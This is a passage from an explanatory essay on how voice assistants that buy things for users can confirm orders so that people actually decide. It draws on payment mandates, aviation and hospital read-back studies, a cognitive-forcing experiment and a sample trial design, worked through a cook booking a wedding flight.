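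Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in and payments, describes it as the evidence of what the user approved. It ties the user's identity to a cryptographic key, records the limits the user set, and shows the merchant and the bank only the parts each needs. It can work with or without AP2. The companies have contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance, which plans to develop common standards.

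A signature proves that someone approved particular words, but not that they understood them or thought of everything important. The cook might authorise "a direct flight on Friday under $700" and forget about the Thursday dinner. The agent would then follow the mandate exactly and buy the wrong flight. Under AP2, the shopping agent also drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants. If the agent has misunderstood, the cook has to catch the mistake while reading the draft, as with an ordinary confirmation.

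Mandates should be more useful in a dispute over whether an agent broke its instructions. If the cook set a limit of $700 and the agent paid $900, the records would show it. But AP2 leaves it to others to handle disputes, so the records don't determine who refunds the cook.

### Sorting the cook's requests

Each of these arrangements suits a different kind of request. The table matches them to requests the cook might make in an ordinary month.

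| Request | What a mistake could cost | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Dim the kitchen lights | A few seconds | Act at once and let the cook undo it |
| Buy a returnable toaster | Postage and some trouble | Buy it within a monthly limit and send a written receipt |
| Order the usual groceries | Food that nobody eats | Announce the order and leave several hours to object |
| Buy a flight if the fare drops below $500 | Up to $500 | Have the cook approve the dates, times and price limit in writing beforehand |
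| Buy the $640 flight now | $640 | Ask first |
| Tell the cousin that the cook isn't coming | A hurt relative | Ask first |
| Move the cook's savings to a new account | Possibly everything | Refuse, or require a separate check by the bank |

People will reasonably want different arrangements. Someone on a tight budget may want to be asked before the agent buys the toaster, and someone who can't use a screen may need to hear the mandate read aloud. But preferences aren't always a good guide to risk. Many participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to need much checking, although agents often got it wrong.

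An assistant could also learn when to ask. Zhou and colleagues propose that it should update its estimate of its own accuracy as it succeeds or fails, and stop to ask less often as it improves. That works only if it can tell success from failure. If it counts every "yes" as a success, it will ask less and less often when a cook approves everything without listening. Returns, cancellations and complaints would be better evidence, although they would miss mistakes the cook never notices.

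## How can an interface keep the spoken decision deliberate?

Asking the cook to confirm the $640 flight only helps if the cook thinks before answering. When it asks, the interface can repeat the price, have the cook say it aloud or look at a phone, or remind the cook of the Thursday dinner.

The table gives possible wording for seven designs. In each case the assistant hasn't bought anything yet.

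| Design | What the assistant says | What makes it buy | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | "One ticket, Friday morning, $640, no refund. Shall I buy it?" | "Yes" | Works |
| Naming the order | "To buy it, tell me the day and the price." | "Friday, six-forty" | Works, but is hard for some speakers |
| Another channel | "The order is on your phone. Tap Buy if you want it." | The tap | Needs a physical button instead |
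| Pause | "I'll ask you about this flight again at eight. I won't buy it before then." | A yes at eight | Works |
| Alternatives | "Friday for $640, Thursday for $690, or leave it for now?" | Choosing a flight | Works for two flights, but not for six |
| The user's view first | "Before I look, when do you need to be there, and what would you like to spend?" | Nothing yet | Works |
| Separate turns | "I'd take the Friday flight. It's direct and costs $640." | Nothing yet; "do that" only starts an order | Works |

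### Reading the details back

A *read-back* repeats the details of an order aloud so that someone can hear a mistake and correct it. Some voice products already use one. Numeo's *Voice mode and confirmations*, the documentation for an AI tool that books freight, describes an agent that reads out the price, broker and pickup time, asks whether to book, and waits for a yes. The agent searches and answers questions without asking for confirmation.

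The best evidence comes from air traffic control, where a controller gives a clearance, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of recordings containing 3,576 clearances. Pilots read back 27 of them wrongly, and controllers missed three of those errors. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) reports nine errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions, and controllers missed two of those errors. Pilots made read-back errors less than 1% of the time in each study, and controllers caught 31 of the 36 errors across the two.

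Other studies found that controllers caught far fewer errors. Cardosi cites a study of approach control, which handles aircraft near airports, in which controllers corrected only half of the errors. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which controllers in airport towers left 40% uncorrected, and a later study of approach control in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Different methods may explain much of that gap. In 150 exchanges at New York's JFK airport, Chen and colleagues found that pilots often reordered or omitted details and controllers didn't object, so a strict count could include many harmless differences.

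Hospitals use read-backs when a laboratory telephones an urgent test result. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, had the people who received such calls repeat the message. The laboratories caught 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. The read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught, which is worthwhile if the error is a wrong potassium level. The practice is now common. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* summarises a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back.

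In the kitchen, the assistant is like the pilot because it repeats the order and then carries it out. The cook is like the controller, but a controller composed the clearance and knows what it should contain, while the cook can compare the read-back only with what the assistant said a moment earlier.

So read-back is good at catching transmission errors but may miss judgement errors. If the cook meant the Thursday flight by "that" and the assistant says "Friday", the cook has a fair chance of noticing. But a controller who clears an aircraft to the wrong altitude will hear the pilot repeat that altitude correctly. Likewise, an accurate read-back of the Friday flight will sound right to a cook who has forgotten the dinner.

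The read-back should also be short. In Cardosi's recordings, the rate of read-back errors doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% when a clearance contained four pieces of information instead of three. Clearances with five or more made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. AeroSafety World's *Say No More* (2009), summarising a later government study, notes that the number of separate topics mattered more than the length of the message. Cardosi suggests that two short messages may work better than one long one. Pilots have to repeat what they hear and the cook only has to check it, so the numbers won't carry over exactly. Still, an assistant that recites the airline, flight number, both airports, both times, the fare and the refund rule in one go is probably giving the user too much to check.

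The read-back also has to match the order, which it didn't when Alexa read Tuohy the wrong weekday. A safer assistant would generate the read-back from the booking it is about to send and use ordinary code to work out the weekday. Chen and colleagues are developing software that compares what the controller and pilot say and raises an alert if they differ. A voice assistant could similarly compare its spoken summary with the airline's order form.

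### Making the reply name the order

Pilots sometimes answer a clearance with just "roger". Cardosi points out that this gives the controller no chance to hear a mistake. Someone in the kitchen who answers a voice assistant's recommendation with just "okay" likewise gives it no chance to detect one.

A stray "okay" can't trigger a purchase if the cook has to say "Friday, six-forty" to confirm it. If the cook mishears the price and says "Friday, four-sixty", the assistant can correct them before taking the money. A plain "yes" would also hide the fact that a cook who can't remember the price at all didn't know what they were about to spend.

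Doctors use a similar technique called teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they have been told. *'Teach back' technique improves patient safety* (2007) reports that the National Quality Forum, an American health care organisation, included it among 30 safe practices. The article also recommends open-ended questions over yes/no questions. That supports asking for more than a yes, but a patient explaining how to take a drug has to think much more than a shopper repeating a number.

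The main weakness is that people can parrot the confirmation. If the assistant says, "To confirm, say 'buy for $640'," the cook can repeat the phrase without taking it in. "Tell me the day and the price" is slightly better because the cook has to pick out the details, but someone who heard them five seconds ago can still do that without thinking. Naming the price also doesn't make anyone consider whether the flight is a good one.

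The assistant should accept "yeah, the six-forty one" as readily as a perfectly worded answer. The JFK exchanges suggest that people vary their wording even in a profession with strict rules for it. Even this lenient check will tire someone with a speech impairment, and a strong accent or a noisy extractor fan could make the assistant keep mishearing the number. Those users need another way to confirm.

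### Moving the commitment to a phone or a button

The assistant can show the order on the cook's phone and wait for a tap. A spoken yes does not prove who spoke, and *Voice Confirmation*, an entry in AI Design Patterns' online catalogue of interface designs, suggests backing it up with a paired screen, a physical button or a check of the speaker's voice, depending on the risk.

A phone screen helps most with the price, which Park and colleagues' voicebot users remembered badly. The cook can reread "$640, non-refundable" and check the date against a calendar. Aviation is also moving some instructions from speech to text. Lennertz and colleagues found nine read-back errors in a study done before controllers in Kansas City began sending pilots some instructions as text. Eight of the errors were wrong radio frequencies, which are strings of digits that are easy to mishear but that a pilot can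 reread when they are written down.

Lennertz and colleagues also point out that a controller can send the wrong text and a pilot can misread it. Likewise, a written order lets the cook check it, but the cook can still tap Buy without reading it.

Requiring a button press on the speaker prevents a television or a passing remark from triggering a ticket purchase, and it needs no screen. The button doesn't show what is being ordered, so the assistant should also read the order back. Pressing a button on a speaker or phone is less convenient than speaking, and an assistant that requires a tap on a phone should let people who can't easily use one choose a spoken alternative beforehand.

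### Making the reply wait

A pause can last seconds or hours. With a short pause, the assistant ignores any "okay" said while it is still speaking or in the second or two afterwards. This screens out polite acknowledgements and answers given before the user has heard the price. It adds little inconvenience, although a user who interrupts with a sincere "yes" will have to repeat it.

In the long version, the assistant asks again after dinner. By then the recommendation is a little less fresh in the cook's mind, and the cook has both hands free and may have mentioned the trip to somebody who remembers the Thursday dinner. If the cook doesn't answer, the assistant doesn't buy, whereas with a veto window the purchase would go through.

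Waiting can cost the user money, because the fare may rise by eight o'clock. It also makes no sense for a pizza order. And if nothing changes during the wait, the user may just give the same yes later and be slightly more irritated.

### Offering something to choose between

"Okay" doesn't answer the question "Friday for $640, Thursday for $690, or leave it for now?" If the cook says it, the assistant has to ask which option they mean. The question may also help the cook notice a judgement error, because hearing "Thursday" could remind them of the dinner.

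Experiments by Munz and Morwitz suggest that a spoken list should be very short, perhaps two flights and the option of doing nothing, and that the assistant should read out only the differences between the flights. If it adds a third flight with a different refund rule, the cook may take the first one just to end the list.

The company behind the assistant also chooses the alternatives. It could pair the flight it wants to sell with an obviously worse one, leaving the cook no real choice. The cook also has to be able to say "Leave it for now" without getting three reminders the next day.

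The interface can also let the user change the order. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. Most prompts in the products offered yes or no, often with a way to remember the answer for next time. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it. Editing is easy in speech, where the cook can say "yes, but on Thursday". Because this changes the order, the assistant needs to look up the new price and read it back before buying.

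### Asking before advising

Most of the designs so far act after the assistant has given its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think for themselves before or while they receive the advice. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to avoid jumping to a diagnosis.

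In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

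- They made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the advice was wrong, people who saw it right away followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove. The forcing designs lowered that to 48% and raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

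The result for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, was weaker. People followed the wrong advice 30% of the time when they saw it immediately and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people scored about the same with either approach, at 35% and 33%. Forcing people to think helped when the AI was wrong but didn't improve their performance overall. It makes most sense for purchases where a bad recommendation costs much more than a good one saves.

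Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, though the figures show a fairly mild dislike. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but the last two differences were not statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks its confirmation design by customer satisfaction may therefore pick a bad one.

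The benefits were also uneven. For the complete decision, forcing raised the share of correct answers after wrong advice from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts when they only had to pick the ingredient to remove.

None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The wait it tested also came before the advice, when people could form their own idea, so it provides little evidence about a pause between hearing a recommendation and accepting it.

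The cook can't choose a flight before hearing which flights exist, but the assistant can first ask for requirements, such as when the cook has to arrive and how much they want to spend. Answering takes less thought than making a full first decision, but the answers also improve the search, which was not possible in the meal experiment. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 test on programming tasks with missing details, in which letting agents ask questions improved their success by up to 74%. Helping an agent learn what its user wants is different from getting the user to think harder, but both would help with the flight.

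People may also accept an interruption more readily when they can see how it helps them. Most participants in the 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues liked the extra checkpoints, which usually saved time. But people can't see the benefit of a forcing design if they don't know that the advice was wrong. They might respond better if the assistant says why it is asking: "When do you need to be there? I don't want to book you something that lands too late."

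### Keeping advice and orders in separate turns

The last design bars the assistant from recommending something and offering to carry it out in the same turn. The assistant can say, "I'd take the Friday flight. It's direct and costs $640," but it can't add, "Want me to book it?" If the user answers, "Do that," the reply starts an order, and the assistant then presents the terms in a new turn.

In that new turn, "$640, non-refundable" clearly describes something the cook is about to pay for. The rule also stops the assistant from asking for a commitment when it is most persuasive.

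On its own, requiring the assistant to present an order in a separate turn before payment catches little beyond accidental orders. A cook can say "do that" and then "yes" without thinking about the purchase. The extra exchange may also annoy someone who did mean to order. But software can enforce the rule. The payment program can stay locked until the assistant has presented the order, and an auditor can search the logs for purchases that broke the rule.

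### The flight, bought again

Using all seven designs at once would exhaust the user. For the flight, an interface could reasonably ask about the trip first, offer one alternative, take the order in a separate turn, and accept either a tap on the phone or a reply that names the day and price.

The cook asks the kitchen speaker, "What's the best way to get to my cousin's wedding?" The assistant says, "When do you need to be there, and what would you like to spend?" The cook, chopping onions, says, "It's on Saturday afternoon. Under seven hundred, if you can."

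After searching, the assistant says, "I'd take the direct flight on Friday morning, for $640. There's also a direct one on Thursday morning for $690. Or you can leave it for now." The cook says, "Okay, do that."

"Friday or Thursday?" the assistant asks. The cook stops chopping. "Oh, Thursday. There's a family dinner that night."

The assistant says, "I haven't bought anything yet. The Thursday flight lands at noon and costs $690, with no refund. I've put the order on your phone. To buy it, tap Buy there or tell me the day and the price. Otherwise I won't buy it." The cook says, "Thursday, six-ninety," and the assistant buys the ticket. It adds, "That's booked. The airline will let you cancel for free until this time tomorrow, and the receipt is on your phone."

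This takes perhaps 40 seconds longer than the original purchase, which is tolerable for a $690 ticket but too long for a toaster the buyer can return.

The opening question failed because the cook thought only of the wedding. The cook noticed the mistake after hearing the alternative, but this was partly luck, since a second flight on Friday wouldn't have reminded anyone of Thursday. "Is anything else planned around the wedding?" would have been a better opening question. An assistant should also choose alternatives that differ in something the user hasn't mentioned. If the cook had forgotten the dinner altogether, the assistant could have followed every step as designed and still bought the wrong flight.

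Wang and colleagues classify approval prompts along six dimensions, which make it easier to see what has changed.

| Dimension | The original purchase | The new version |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Some advice, which the assistant treats as an order | A ticket |
| How much an approval covers | One purchase | One purchase, at the stated price |
| What triggers the question | Nothing | Any large payment that is hard to get back |
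| Which answers are possible | Anything that sounds like yes, or a refusal | Naming the order, tapping Buy, changing it or leaving it |
| How the assistant avoids asking too often | It never asks | It searches and compares without permission |
| What the user learns first | The price and refund rule, once, as part of the advice | The day, arrival time, price and refund rule, aloud and in writing |

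The products that Wang and colleagues studied are mostly for coding, computer use and business, and they often do badly on the last row. Their most common prompts cover single commands and show very little, while the most informative displays, such as a plan or a list of changes to a file, come with rarer kinds of approval. Many products reduce questions with an "always allow" button, which gradually widens what the agent may do without asking. In a kitchen, a cook might say "stop asking me" about a shopping list and later find that the agent had also stopped asking about flights.

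The classification doesn't cover whether the user answers by voice or by hand, how long they have to answer, or what the assistant said just before the question, all of which matter in speech. Two spoken prompts could match on all six dimensions and still get very different amounts of thought from users if one comes straight after a sales pitch.

### Testing whether people are deciding

A company can test the new dialogue by putting wrong recommendations into it on purpose. The trial should use volunteers and no real tickets, because a wrong recommendation in a live shop could cost a customer money.

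Each participant could get a short trip description, including the Thursday dinner, the day before booking a flight by voice while preparing a meal. A bonus based on how well the flight fits the trip would give them a reason to care about the choice. The researchers would randomly assign people to the original dialogue, a plain read-back or the full combination. They would also plant errors. In some trials the assistant would read back a different flight from the one the participant accepted (a transmission error), and in others it would recommend a flight that lands after the dinner (a judgement error). A read-back should work much better against transmission errors than judgement errors, and a single combined score would not show that difference.

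The main result is the share of wrong recommendations that people refuse, compared with the share of good recommendations they refuse. Without that comparison, a dialogue so tedious that everyone gives up would seem to help people spot every wrong recommendation.

Researchers could measure reversals and regret by giving participants a day to cancel, then showing them the full details a week later and asking whether they would make the same choice again. Neither measure is enough alone. A low cancellation rate may mean that people chose well or that they never noticed their mistakes, and people can regret a sensible choice because the weather was bad. The researchers should also ask participants who refused a good flight whether they wish they had taken it.

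A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often people refuse wrong recommendations. If they refuse three of ten, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were only 7%, three or more refusals in ten would still happen about one time in 40. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. The same result is compatible with a design that almost never works and with one that catches most mistakes.

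| Refused | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Comparing two designs takes more data than measuring one. If people catch 30% of mistakes with one design and 50% with the other, researchers need about 93 wrong recommendations per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each participant hears three wrong recommendations, as in each round of the meal experiment, that requires at least 31 people per design, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar.

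Those three mistakes were among 12 scored questions, so a quarter of the advice was wrong. People who see that many errors have good reason to stay alert, so a trial like this would probably make every design look better than it would in a kitchen. If only 3% of the recommendations were wrong, the researchers would need about 3,100 recommendations per design to collect 93 mistakes. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing more than 1,000 people and showing each one a single dangerous command. A company that sells flights by voice to millions of customers could do the same.
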